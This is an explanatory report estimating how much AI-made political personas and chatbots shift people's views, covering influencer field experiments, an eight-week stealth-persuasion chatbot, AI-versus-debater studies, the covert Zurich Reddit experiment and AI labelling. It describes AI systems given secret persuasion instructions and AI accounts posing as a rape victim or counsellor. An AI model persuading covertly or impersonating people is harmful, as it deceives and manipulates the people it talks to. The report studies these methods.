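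Participants who took the quizzes reported watching 11 to 15 more videos from each influencer than the control group did, and those who shared their YouTube histories had watched six to eight videos per influencer. The average member of the control group had watched about one video from all five influencers combined. Participants without quizzes watched far less, so Chmel and colleagues focused on the quiz-takers. Their published plan had proposed averaging across all three levels of encouragement, which would probably have given smaller effects.

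Co-authors who manage the Better Internet Initiative helped to design the experiment and interpret the results, but only the academics handled the data.

### Views, donations and votes

The table shows by how many standard deviations the quiz-takers and the group that received texts differed from the pure control group. A positive number means more liberal, more informed or more active. An asterisk means the 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

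| Outcome | Mostly apolitical influencers | Political influencers | Non-political influencers | Texts and emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy views, before the election | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Policy views, January | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Donations to liberal causes, January | 0.21* | 0.15* | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Overall political position, before the election | 0.04 | 0.08* | −0.07* | 0.03 |
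| Overall political position, January | 0.08 | 0.10* | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Political knowledge and interest, before the election | 0.19* | 0.36* | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Political participation, before the election | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.04 |

On policy views, Chmel and colleagues emphasise the comparison with the placebo group, who followed non-political influencers. Just before the election, people who followed either kind of progressive influencer were 0.12 to 0.15 SD more liberal than the placebo group. They were only 0.03 to 0.05 SD more liberal than people who were not assigned any influencers, a difference that could easily be chance. The placebo group's move to the right accounts for about two thirds of its gap with followers of the mostly apolitical progressive influencers and four fifths of its gap with followers of the political ones. By January the gap with the placebo group had disappeared.

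The donations are more convincing evidence. In January, participants decided how to divide $100 among up to two of ten organisations, and the researchers promised to carry out 50 randomly chosen decisions. In the control group, 61% gave to at least one liberal organisation, such as Planned Parenthood. The share was 13 percentage points higher among people who had followed mostly apolitical influencers and about 8 points higher among those who had followed political ones. Support for conservative organisations hardly changed. Gratitude for the quiz money can't explain this, because the placebo group could earn just as much and its donations were close to the control group's on the overall index.

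The results on voting are hard to interpret. People who followed political influencers were 6.5 points more likely than the placebo group to report voting for Kamala Harris, with an interval from about 0 to 13 points, but 8.4 points less likely to report voting for a Democrat for the Senate. It seems unlikely that the same videos won votes for Harris and lost them for her party's Senate candidates, so chance probably played a large part in at least one of these results. Against the pure control group, the gain for Harris was 2.9 points, with an interval that includes zero. Chmel and colleagues advise caution about the presidential result for a similar reason.

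Voter registration, turnout and protest attendance stayed about the same, and the data rule out a rise in overall participation of more than about 0.1 standard deviations. Attached followers might still share posts or argue online. Chmel and colleagues cite a study by Dekoninck and Schmuck (2022) in which political influencers mobilised people to take part in politics online.

Political knowledge rose the most. Before the election, participants answered three questions about current politics, such as which state Tim Walz governed. The control group got 43% right, while people who followed political influencers got 62% and people who followed mostly apolitical ones got 53%. The last group did not report following politics more closely, although Harff's survey suggests that people who see occasional political posts would. They may have picked up news without noticing.

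After Chmel and colleagues corrected for making 94 comparisons, the gains in knowledge and donations held up best. Up to 30% of the seemingly positive effects on policy and party preferences could be false positives.

### The rightward move in the placebo group

People who followed comedians and travel vloggers unexpectedly became more conservative. Chmel and colleagues suggest that the quizzes led people to spend more time on social media, where the political content was more conservative than the participants, who were fairly liberal. They also suggest that the conservative posts may have been more persuasive than the liberal ones.

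The viewing data don't fit either explanation very well. The typical member of the control group who shared a YouTube history watched 930 videos during the experiment, of which about 7%, or roughly 70, were political. The placebo group reported spending about 13% more time on social media. If their viewing rose by that much, they would have seen around nine extra political videos from both sides, which is unlikely to move anyone by 0.1 SD. The people who shared their histories also did not watch significantly more videos in total. Instagram and TikTok may have shown them more politics than YouTube did, but Chmel and colleagues had no Instagram histories and very few from TikTok.

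Chance is at least as plausible an explanation for the rightward move on policy views, since its interval runs from about −0.20 to 0.01 SD and so includes zero. The group also became less favourable to the Democrats, but this adds less evidence than it seems to because the same people were answering related questions. The move also shows how much the choice of comparison group matters. The effect of adding a political account to a person's feed is best estimated by comparing its followers with people who were left alone. Comparing them with the placebo group instead separates the effect of the progressive content from that of the extra screen time.

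All the political influencers in the experiment were progressive, whereas most of the known synthetic personas support Trump. Conservative influencers might have had larger effects, but the experiment did not test this.

### Trust with little politics, or plenty of politics

Chmel and colleagues propose two ways influencers might persuade. An influencer who rarely mentions politics may earn followers' trust, which makes each political video more persuasive, while one who talks about politics every day may persuade through the volume of political content.

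The paper's main evidence for the trust route is that political and mostly apolitical progressive influencers had similar effects, although the mostly apolitical ones made far fewer political videos. The quiz-takers watched around 60 videos from their five influencers. Based on the shares the language model found, about 12 of these were political for the mostly apolitical influencers and 46 for the political ones. Dividing the effects on donations by these numbers gives 0.017 SD per political video for the mostly apolitical influencers and 0.003 SD for the political ones, a fivefold difference.

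But this calculation assumes that the fortieth political video changes views as much as the fourth. If people change their minds mainly when they first hear an argument, viewers of 12 videos and viewers of 46 could shift by the same amount even if they trusted the influencers equally. A mismatch between the topics of the videos and the survey questions is a less likely explanation. Although the mostly apolitical influencers concentrated on the issues in the survey, the political ones still covered the economy and health far more often.

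Chmel and colleagues also found that participants rated the mostly apolitical influencers as more informative and trustworthy than the others. Because the researchers assigned the influencers at random, the difference in ratings is an effect of whom people followed, but it may not be an effect of avoiding politics. The Better Internet Initiative picks its influencers partly for their rapport with their audiences, so they were probably more likeable than most people who make videos about food.

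The most direct evidence about attachment is that the effects were largest among participants who felt most connected to their influencers and trusted them most. If the connection caused the larger effects, that would matter a great deal for judging a persona. But Chmel and colleagues randomised the influencers and did not randomise how connected participants felt, which participants reported after weeks of watching, so the study can't show whether the connection was the cause.

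One alternative explanation is that persuasion came first. Someone whom the videos had convinced about drug prices would probably also rate the person who made them as trustworthy. Another is that people who watch more videos become both more persuaded and more attached. Suppose that each video moves a participant's views by 0.002 SD, regardless of attachment. A participant who enjoys the influencers and watches 80 videos moves by 0.16 SD, while one who does the minimum and watches 20 moves by 0.04 SD. The first participant also feels more connected, simply from having seen more of the influencers' lives. Comparing the two would show an effect four times as large in the more attached person, even though attachment did not cause the difference.

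Participants with more conservative or less settled views moved somewhat more than the rest, so the influencers weren't only confirming what people already thought. This makes prior agreement a weaker objection here than it is to the surveys. However, Chmel and colleagues describe their analysis of how persuasion works as exploratory.

The texts and emails offer another partial test, because they covered the same issues without an influencer. They raised donations to liberal causes by 0.08 SD, compared with 0.21 SD for the mostly apolitical influencers, which fits the idea that a familiar messenger helps. But the difference in time spent could also explain the gap, since reading five bullet points a fortnight takes a minute or two and the videos took much longer. On general progressive beliefs, such as whether government should restrain market power, the texts did about as well as the influencers.

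A proper test would randomly vary how strongly viewers bond with an influencer. One group could watch the influencer's personal videos for several weeks while another watched equally long videos by the same person with nothing personal in them. Both groups would then see the same political videos, and any difference in opinion between them would come from the personal content. Until somebody does this, persuasion through trust and persuasion through repeated exposure are both reasonable hypotheses that fit the data.

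### What paying people to follow does to the estimate

Chmel and colleagues argue that their results may understate influencers' effect, because people who choose to follow an influencer probably form stronger bonds than people who are paid to. The participants had followed their influencers for less than five months, while some fans have followed theirs for years. Participants kept watching after the payments stopped, so at least some had come to like the content.

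The payments could also make the effects look larger than in ordinary life. Participants who shared their YouTube histories watched 9.5 times as much of the influencers' content in weeks when a quiz was open as in other weeks. Some were probably cramming, and people watch more carefully when they expect questions. Participants who received only a recommendation, or were paid a dollar per follow, watched about 30% as much extra content as the quiz-takers. If persuasion falls in proportion, an effect of 0.10 SD would shrink to 0.03 SD.

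Conservatives' views changed somewhat more than other participants' in this experiment, but few conservatives would choose to follow a progressive commentator. Most voluntary followers already agree with the commentator, so their views have less room to change. A political account's real audience could therefore be more attached to it than the paid participants were and still change their views less.

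So the lower bound is most plausible for influencers whose followers came for something other than politics. Those followers have a bond with the influencer but haven't been selected for their opinions. Their attachment may not survive a change of subject, though. Chmel and colleagues cite a study by Kim and York (2025), which found that loyal commenters on influencers' Instagram accounts disengaged when the influencers suddenly turned political after the Israel–Hamas conflict began. A synthetic persona that builds an audience with selfies and jokes could likewise lose some of the people it was meant to persuade if it moves into politics.

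### Smaller effects and other yardsticks

Other experiments with influencers have found less. Chmel and colleagues report that Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave (2025) ran a month-long field experiment with college students and found no change in attitudes. A month may be too short, since the effects in the larger experiment came from several months of viewing, though its clearest attitude effects disappeared within about two months of the election. Schmuck and colleagues (2022) found greater political interest in a small German panel. This fits Harff's survey, and the panel has the advantage of questioning the same people more than once.

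Age might matter as well. The experiment by Chmel and colleagues included only people aged 18 to 45. Arceneaux et al. (2025), in *Popularity or Partisanship*, set out to compare how teenagers and adults respond to social and political endorsements on social media, and predicted in advance that the two groups would treat political posts differently. If they do, an estimate based on adults could be wrong for a persona with a teenage audience.

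An effect of 0.1 SD is small for an individual. On a 0-to-100 scale of warmth towards the Democratic Party, the control group's SD was about 32, so 0.1 SD is around three points. But campaigns rarely achieve more. Chmel and colleagues compare their results with an experiment by Broockman and Kalla, in which watching CNN instead of Fox News for nearly six hours a week over four weeks moved people's political preferences by roughly 0.05 to 0.07 SD. In another study they cite, people who saw about 140 political adverts on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 campaign barely changed their attitudes.

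These comparisons slightly favor the influencers, because the 0.10 SD figure is the best result for overall political position against the pure control group. It also comes from people who could earn up to $180 for watching, whereas advertisers don't pay viewers to remember their adverts. Still, about an hour of video in total from five influencers seems to have had about as much effect as more than 20 hours of cable news, which is impressive even if the true effect is half as large.

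### Candidates who act like influencers

If an influencer's manner creates closeness, and closeness persuades, politicians should gain by copying that manner. Strategists in both American parties now advise candidates to do so. Survey results seem to back this advice, since parasocial bonds are among the strongest predictors of support for a candidate, rivalling party loyalty.

Sui (2026) tested this advice in *Should Candidates Campaign Like Influencers?* The first part of the study covered 16,572 Instagram Reels (short videos) from 200 accounts of state legislative candidates. Candidates often used informal visuals, which were associated with more engagement, but rarely used relational cues, the phrases and gestures used to address viewers as friends.

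Sui then ran two preregistered experiments with AI-generated videos of a candidate. The videos varied in visual style and in whether the script addressed viewers in a relational way, but the candidate's face, voice and message stayed the same. This isolates the effects of style and script much better than comparing two real politicians, who differ in many ways at once. Neither the informal style nor the relational script made viewers feel closer to the candidate, and both made the candidate seem less competent. "Likes aren't votes," a candidate for the South Carolina legislature told Sui in an interview.

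The survey results may differ from the experimental ones because people feel close to a candidate they already support, in which case imitating closeness wouldn't win anyone over. But the experiments tested the cues that are supposed to start a bond, and a bond takes weeks or months to grow. The videos were also synthetic, and the generated faces may have conveyed less warmth than a real candidate would have. Earlier experiments make this less likely, since people often responded to human-looking virtual influencers nearly as warmly as to real ones.

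Sui's explanation is that voters and followers want different things. Voters are choosing someone to hold office, and they judge competence from cues such as face, voice and clothes. Viewers also judge informality by what they expect of a person's role, so a chat from an unmade bed can make a lifestyle influencer seem authentic but a future lawmaker seem unprofessional. An influencer's followers aren't choosing someone for a job, so they can enjoy the company and pick up an opinion along the way, and the influencer loses little by seeming a bit silly.

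Synthetic personas usually resemble influencers in this respect, because they comment on politics without asking anyone to elect them. Cal can complain about the fuel tax in muddy overalls, which even help him because viewers expect farmers to be muddy. A persona who claims a job with strict standards is more exposed, because viewers who know the job can judge her by those standards, as the veterans did when they noticed the first name on Jessica Foster's uniform.

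## Estimating how much a synthetic persona changes political views

No published experiment seems to have had people follow an AI-made political character for several weeks and then measured whether their views changed. *Artificial influencers, artificial designs?*, a systematic review, covers 157 experiments on virtual influencers, but the experiments closest to politics record how people react to a character they have just met. An estimate for a persona with a following therefore has to come from related research, mostly on AI chatbots that argue about politics and on human influencers, who shifted people's political position by about 0.1 SD in the best experiment.

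### Experiments with AI-made presenters

The closest experiment took place in South Africa, where the Cape Independence movement wants the Western Cape province to leave the country. The public associates the movement with the White minority, and allied groups have used AI to invent non-White supporters for their campaign material. Wack and Parry (2025), in *Synthetic Diversity*, rebuilt one of these advertisements with AI-generated presenters of different ethnicities reading the same script. They randomly assigned residents of the province to watch one presenter or no video, and analysed answers from 875 people. Participants said how warmly they felt towards the movement and how many of 100 residents they thought would vote for it.

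Black participants thought the movement had more public support if they saw the Black presenter rather than one of the others. Those who saw the Black presenter also felt warmer towards the movement, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Wack and Parry report standardised coefficients of 0.12 and 0.10. If a third of the Black participants saw the Black presenter, these correspond to gaps of about 0.25 and 0.21 SD, each with a margin of error of about 0.22.

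There are good reasons to discount these gaps, though they look large next to the 0.1 SD effect of months of following human influencers. They are the strongest results from several comparisons. In the full sample, seeing a presenter of one's own ethnicity made a difference of less than 0.1 SD, which could easily be chance. Participants also answered within minutes of watching, so the effect had no time to fade. Finally, the study compared presenters, so the gaps show how much a matching face adds to a message rather than the effect of the whole video.

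*Justice behind the virtual mask* examined virtual influencers who supported racial movements. The race of the character's creator affected how credible people found the character, but the character's own race had no substantial effect by itself. This conflicts with the South African result less than it seems to, because followers of an undisclosed persona don't know it has a creator and can respond only to the character's supposed identity.

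### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued in passing

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion over a much longer period. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups after a month of ordinary use.

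For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, such as in conversations about jobs or household money. The other two groups used the same chatbot without these instructions. During the final survey, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

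Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved views by 0.034 SD, with an interval from about 0 to 0.07. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. When Velez and colleagues treated a question about a $1,500 monthly payment as if it were a ballot proposal, the stealth chatbot shifted about 1 person in 100, and the open conversation shifted about 21 in 100.

Part of the reason is that many people never encountered the argument. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to the platform, and by the end 60% had been in one. If the other 40% didn't change, the average effect among those who had was 0.034 / 0.60, or about 0.06 SD. Velez and colleagues did a similar calculation with a stricter measure of exposure and got 0.068 SD. By either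 estimate, people who heard the argument moved only about a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation, so missed exposure explains less than half of the gap.

Length probably explains more of it. The median stealth conversation had 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the median open one. If persuasion were proportional to the number of words, 54 words would produce an effect of about 0.09 SD, not far from what Velez and colleagues found.

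Forgetting may account for some of the rest. Among people who had an opportunity for such a conversation in the day before the final survey, the stealth effect was 0.099 SD, about three times the overall figure. This comparison is not randomised, so people who talk to a chatbot about money just before a survey may differ from those who don't.

Velez and colleagues used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the chatbot would find. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys also found no sign that the effect grew over time. These results are some evidence against the theory that a persona persuades by accumulating many small exposures, although even the most exposed third averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations.

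The experiment also provides a rough test of whether trust matters. The effect was 0.060 SD among people who had trusted the platform beforehand and 0.021 SD among the rest. The difference could easily be due to chance, so the data are compatible with trust tripling the effect and with trust making no difference.

Only some of this carries over to a synthetic persona. People opened the chatbot to get something done, and it had to wait for a suitable moment. Cal's operator can have him bring up the fuel tax at any time, so the 60% ceiling on exposure doesn't apply to followers who see the posts. Followers also chose Cal for his company, and if a bond makes people more receptive, their views should change more than chatbot users' views did.

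Other differences suggest a smaller effect for the persona. The chatbot argued against what each person already thought, while most of a persona's followers probably agree with it. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it is an obscure issue on which few Americans have firm opinions. They expect smaller effects on polarised issues, which most political personas post about.

The modest effect of a brief political remark in the middle of something else applies best to personas, since they usually deliver their politics that way. The stealth group also became slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, by 0.13 SD, and less willing to keep using it. So even restrained persuasion reduced goodwill, which might matter more for a persona that depends on affection.

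### What AI achieves in conversation

The open conversation's 0.36 SD effect is typical of a growing body of research in which AI changes people's minds by talking with them. In a study in *Nature* led by Hause Lin, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale after about six minutes. According to AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, this is roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. PsyPost reports that about a third of the initial shift remained weeks later, and that the chatbots were less than half as persuasive when researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence.

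*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with champion debaters who had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and stood to win up to £1,000. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control conversation, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more.

But the advantage depended on how much the AI wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was as persuasive as debaters who had trained against it. A persona that posts 40-word captions on social media therefore loses much of this advantage.

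AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Conversations with the AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants also gave £0.08 more of their bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition. In the second, the share who chose that organisation over another charity rose by 6.1 points.

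The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. The signature results may matter more for a persona than the opinion results, since most of its audience already agrees with it. It might get them to sign, donate or share while changing few minds. The field experiment with human influencers is consistent with this for donations, but not for political participation in general.

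None of these effects transfers directly to a post. Unlike a post, a conversation partner can answer a person's particular objection. Participants in these studies stayed for many minutes because the researchers paid them, while a bored follower can scroll on after two seconds. The AI also packed its replies with information, which was the main reason opinions changed, while a persona mostly offers a mood and a slogan.

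In *LLM-Generated Messages Can Persuade Humans on Policy Issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues found across three experiments with 4,829 people that one-way, AI-written messages changed attitudes even on polarised policies such as an assault weapons ban. But participants read the messages in a survey, which takes more attention than reading a caption under a selfie.

A face and a voice may add less than one would expect. *Let's Get Reel* (2026), a preregistered experiment on international relations scenarios, compared AI-generated video with three kinds of written description, and the video did not produce the strongest emotional responses. Dolan (2026) reports in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more* that, in live political phone calls between AI and 4,300 American adults, whether the caller sounded male or female made no meaningful difference to persuasion.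 Neither study tested a character people had come to like, but both make it doubtful that an appealing avatar makes an argument much more persuasive on first meeting.

When a persona's operator lets a language model answer messages, the exchanges are closer to those in the conversation studies. The effect on followers who write in may be nearer 0.36 SD than 0.03 SD, if the conversation turns to politics and lasts long enough.

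### The covert experiment on Reddit

The study that looks most like a test of invented people took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to replies they find convincing. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to reply to posts without telling anyone on the forum.

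The accounts' false identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts posted more than 1,700 comments and quotes one whose supposed author worked at a domestic violence shelter.

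The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of the system. The first saw only the post. The second also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's earlier comments. The third was trained on past replies that had won deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 possible replies and another model picked the best. A researcher then checked that the reply was not harmful before it was posted.

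| Source of the reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with a guessed profile of the poster | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI with the post only | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on successful replies | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

According to the draft, AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. The researchers had broken the forum's rules against AI-generated comments, and nobody on the forum had consented to take part. The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, causing an outcry. Retraction Watch later learned that the researchers had not followed recommendations from the university's ethics committee. The lead researcher received a formal warning, Reddit announced legal demands, and the team decided not to publish. The results therefore exist only as a short draft that no journal has reviewed, and nobody else has analysed the data.

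Even without the scandal, the figures would support very little. The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three AI versions, so the comparison among those is sound, but they did not randomise whether a post got an AI or a human reply. The human rate covers every direct reply that users chose to write, including lazy ones, while each AI reply was chosen as the best of 16 candidates. Comparing the AI with experienced users is fairer, and the two best versions still ranked above about 96% and 98% of the forum's experts. But these ranks compare an average from a few hundred AI replies with the records of individual people from an earlier year.

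The AI replied to 1,061 posts, but the researchers discarded those that users later deleted, which left 478. If the three versions had about equal numbers of posts, the average success rate among the 478 was about 15%. Counting every deleted post as a failure would lower it to under 7%. Human replies to deleted posts presumably failed too, so the AI would still lead, but the headline rates depend heavily on which posts are counted.

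A delta is also a weak sign of a changed political view. People go to this forum to have their opinions challenged, and awarding deltas is part of its etiquette. Someone may give one for a single good point and still hold the same opinion the next day, and the researchers did not follow up with anyone.

The biggest gap for judging synthetic personas is that the researchers didn't vary false identity. The draft doesn't compare replies that claimed to come from a survivor or a counsellor with replies that claimed no identity, so it's unclear whether the false identities made the arguments more persuasive. Attachment can't have played much part, because users met each account as a stranger in a single discussion.

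The draft reports that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. This is probably the most useful observation for anyone worried about personas, but it does not show that the accounts were undetectable. A Reddit spokesperson said the platform had identified most of them before the disclosure, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

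### Volume and false consensus

A rival explanation is that personas persuade by making an opinion look common, and attachment may play no part. Someone who scrolls past a nurse, a trucker and a student all praising the same candidate in one evening may conclude that ordinary people like that candidate, and may then feel freer to agree. The viewer doesn't need to remember the characters or feel close to them.

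The 304 pro-Trump TikTok accounts fit this explanation, because their interchangeable characters look more like a crowd than like individuals to get to know. But the accounts would look much the same if their operators only wanted views, so they don't settle the question.

The South African experiment provides the best direct evidence because it measured people's own support for the movement separately from how much support they thought it had. A single AI-generated presenter apparently raised Black viewers' estimate of public support by 0.25 SD. It also raised their own support by 0.21 SD, and the two effects are far too close to tell apart. The data therefore can't show whether viewers supported the movement because it seemed popular or thought it was popular because they supported it.

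Volume might also work by supplying more arguments. Olejnik (2026) argues in *Weaponising AI* that language models let political actors shape attitudes by producing large quantities of plausible, authoritative-sounding information, without psychological profiling. The Reddit draft supports the point about profiling, since knowing the poster's age and politics made almost no difference. But Velez and colleagues found that more exposure did not bring more persuasion, which counts against the point about quantity, at least for repeated arguments from one source. Thirty apparently independent speakers might still have more effect than one speaker heard thirty times.

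Researchers could separate these explanations by showing two groups the same 30 posts over several weeks, with one group seeing them from a single persona and the other from 30 different personas. If attachment causes the persuasion, the first group's views should change more, and the members who report the strongest bonds should change most. If consensus causes it, the second group's views should change more, and its members should also overestimate how many people hold the view.

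The two explanations call for different evidence. Comments and surveys of followers help in assessing attachment. Assessing consensus depends on how many accounts carry the same message and how many of them a typical user sees. An account with no loyal followers could look harmless when judged by attachment and still be part of an effective network.

### The sceptical case after the 2026 midterms

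In a Marist University survey before the American midterm elections of November 2026, 85% of Americans said AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the elections, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. Two weeks after the vote, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there was still no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies. He reasoned that if every campaign and intelligence agency could use technology that out-argues champion debaters, somebody should have seen it working by then.

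Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest. The most convincing explanation is that persuasion needs attention, which is scarce. Velez and colleagues report that in late September 2026, about 0.5% of Americans' conversations with the chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% were requests for advice on how to vote.

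Personas face a milder form of this problem. Feeds show their posts to people who didn't ask for political content, so personas don't have to wait for someone to raise the subject. But their posts compete with everything else on the feed, most of which isn't political.

Simon also distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Most of the evidence on AI concerns persuasion in this sense. A synthetic persona may also offer reasons, but it deceives people if it claims to be a soldier or a farmer, and evidence that AI arguments are highly persuasive doesn't show that such deception works equally well.

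The lack of visible effects is weaker evidence than Tadepalli suggests, though. If personas moved the people who saw them by 0.03 SD, an experiment would need about 17,000 people in each group to detect the effect reliably, and nobody ran such an experiment during the midterms. Observers who compared polls or results across districts would have been even less likely to notice it. The lack of visible effects is a good reason to doubt that personas moved their viewers by several tenths of a standard deviation, but almost no reason to doubt effects of a few hundredths.

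### A worked estimate for one account

The estimate below is for an American political persona with a million followers. It counts people who change sides on one issue because of the account and have not changed back by election day.

The first row reuses the earlier guesses for how many followers are real people who regularly see the posts. The second row keeps only those who can vote in the United States and have no settled view on the issue. No study has measured this share for any persona, but it is probably small because most followers of a partisan account already agree with it, and some live abroad.

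The middle guess for the size of the shift is 0.03 SD. The stealth chatbot had about that effect, and the human influencers would have too without the quiz payments, if persuasion fell in proportion to viewing. The low guess is 0.01 SD, because those participants received five influencers and this estimate is for one persona. The high guess is 0.10 SD, which assumes that one persona shifts views as much as five human influencers whom people were paid to watch.

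To convert a shift into a number of people, the estimate assumes that opinions in the unsettled group follow a bell curve centered on the line between support and opposition. Each shift of 0.01 SD then moves about 0.4% of the group across that line. For the stealth chatbot's shift of 0.034 SD, this predicts a change of 1.4 points, reasonably close to the roughly 1 point that Velez and colleagues found.

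The last row accounts for the effect fading over time. The low guess is based on the *Nature* study, in which a third of the effect remained. The middle guess comes from a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which people talked with a chatbot about the benefits of social media. After three weeks, 60% of the effect remained (0.101 SD, down from 0.168). The high guess includes no fading because the persona keeps posting until election day.

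| Step | Low guess | Middle guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real followers who regularly see the posts | 60,000 | 200,000 | 380,000 |
| Can vote and have no settled view | 5%: 3,000 | 15%: 30,000 | 30%: 114,000 |
| Shift in their views | 0.01 SD | 0.03 SD | 0.10 SD |
| Change sides | 0.4%: 12 | 1.2%: 360 | 4%: 4,560 |
| Have not changed back by election day | One third: 4 | 60%: 216 | All: 4,560 |

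The middle column's final estimate is that about 200 people change sides on an issue, or four per state. The outer columns' estimates differ by a factor of more than a thousand, but the true figure is unlikely to be near either end, because that would require every guess to be wrong in the same direction. Changing sides on an issue is easier than changing one's vote, so the number of changed votes should be lower still.

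We can use the estimate to check how much attachment matters. In the middle column of the earlier calculation, 10,000 of the 200,000 regular viewers, or 5%, felt they knew the character. If attachment triples the persuasive effect on these followers, and they are as likely as the others to have unsettled views, the total rises by 10%, from 216 to about 238. Attached followers are probably more settled in their views, so the real increase would be smaller. Attachment would have to multiply the effect on them about twentyfold to double the total.

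Replies from a language model add a similar amount. Suppose that 2,000 followers each have one serious political conversation with the persona and that 15% of them, or 300, have unsettled views. A shift of 0.36 SD moves about 14% of those 300 to the other side, and 60% of the people who move stay there, which is about 25 people.

Viewers who don't follow the account could matter more than either. Suppose that 10 million people each see one of its posts because the platform recommends it, that 15% of them can vote and are undecided, and that the post moves them by only 0.001 SD. About 600 would change sides, and if a third of the effect lasts, 200 remain on election day, about as many as among the regular followers. No experiment could detect an effect this small, and it could also be zero. The platform knows how many different people saw the posts, and that number would improve an estimate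 like this more than a better measure of followers' attachment to the character.

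## Testing whether disclosure weakens the bond or the persuasion

When people learn that an AI wrote a message, they usually trust its source a little less, but the message persuades them about as much as before. This comes from experiments in which people read a single text from a source they didn't know. There seems to be no published experiment in which people learned that a political character they had followed for months was invented, and the evidence from real cases is only a few anecdotes.

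### What Ruth knows about Cal, and when

Suppose that Cal, the dairy farmer, is an AI-made character. If Ruth sees a notice about this on the first video she watches, she has no bond with him yet, so the notice can affect only what she thinks of that video and whether she comes back. If the notice appears on every post while the bond is forming, repetition may make it sink in, or she may stop noticing it. The third case is exposure after attachment, in which she finds out after following Cal for a year, when she feels that she knows him and has something to lose.

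In each of these situations, Ruth's trust in Cal and her opinion of the fuel tax can change separately. If Cal argued that the tax raises the price of milk, she can stop trusting him and still believe the argument, because it doesn't depend on who made it. If he said that the tax had forced him to sell six cows, learning that he is synthetic should undo the argument completely, because he never had any cows. She might also stay fond of him but stop agreeing with his politics.

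### Labels on a stranger's message

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, ran the clearest test of whether an AI label makes a message less persuasive. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a short message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The AI model GPT-4o wrote all the messages. The researchers told a third of the participants that the author was an expert AI model, told another third that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

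The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. People who saw the AI label were 0.11 points more supportive than people who saw no label, with an interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Even at the low end of that interval, the label would have cancelled only 18% of the persuasion, which practically rules out a label that halves the effect. The label also didn't change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they meant to share it.

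The penalty for the AI label could be larger when the comparison is with the human expert label. The AI label did 1.04 points worse (−2.89 to 0.80), and 1.82 points worse (−3.74 to 0.10) among participants who believed what the researchers had told them about the author. But a platform would be adding labels to messages that otherwise had none, so the comparison with no label is the relevant one for a label policy.

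The experiment could understate or overstate how much a label would affect a persona's followers. In the group without a label, 31% guessed that an AI had written the message and 30% weren't sure. A label adds less for people who are already suspicious, so followers who believe a soldier's selfies are real might react more strongly. But 94.6% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, because the survey put it in front of them. In a feed, many people will miss it. If 30% of people noticed a label and it halved the persuasion among them, the average reduction would be only 15%.

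Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found a loss of trust. Their 3,861 participants came from a random sample of British addresses, which represents the public better than the volunteers in most such studies. In mid-2024, participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and a sentence naming ChatGPT as the author.

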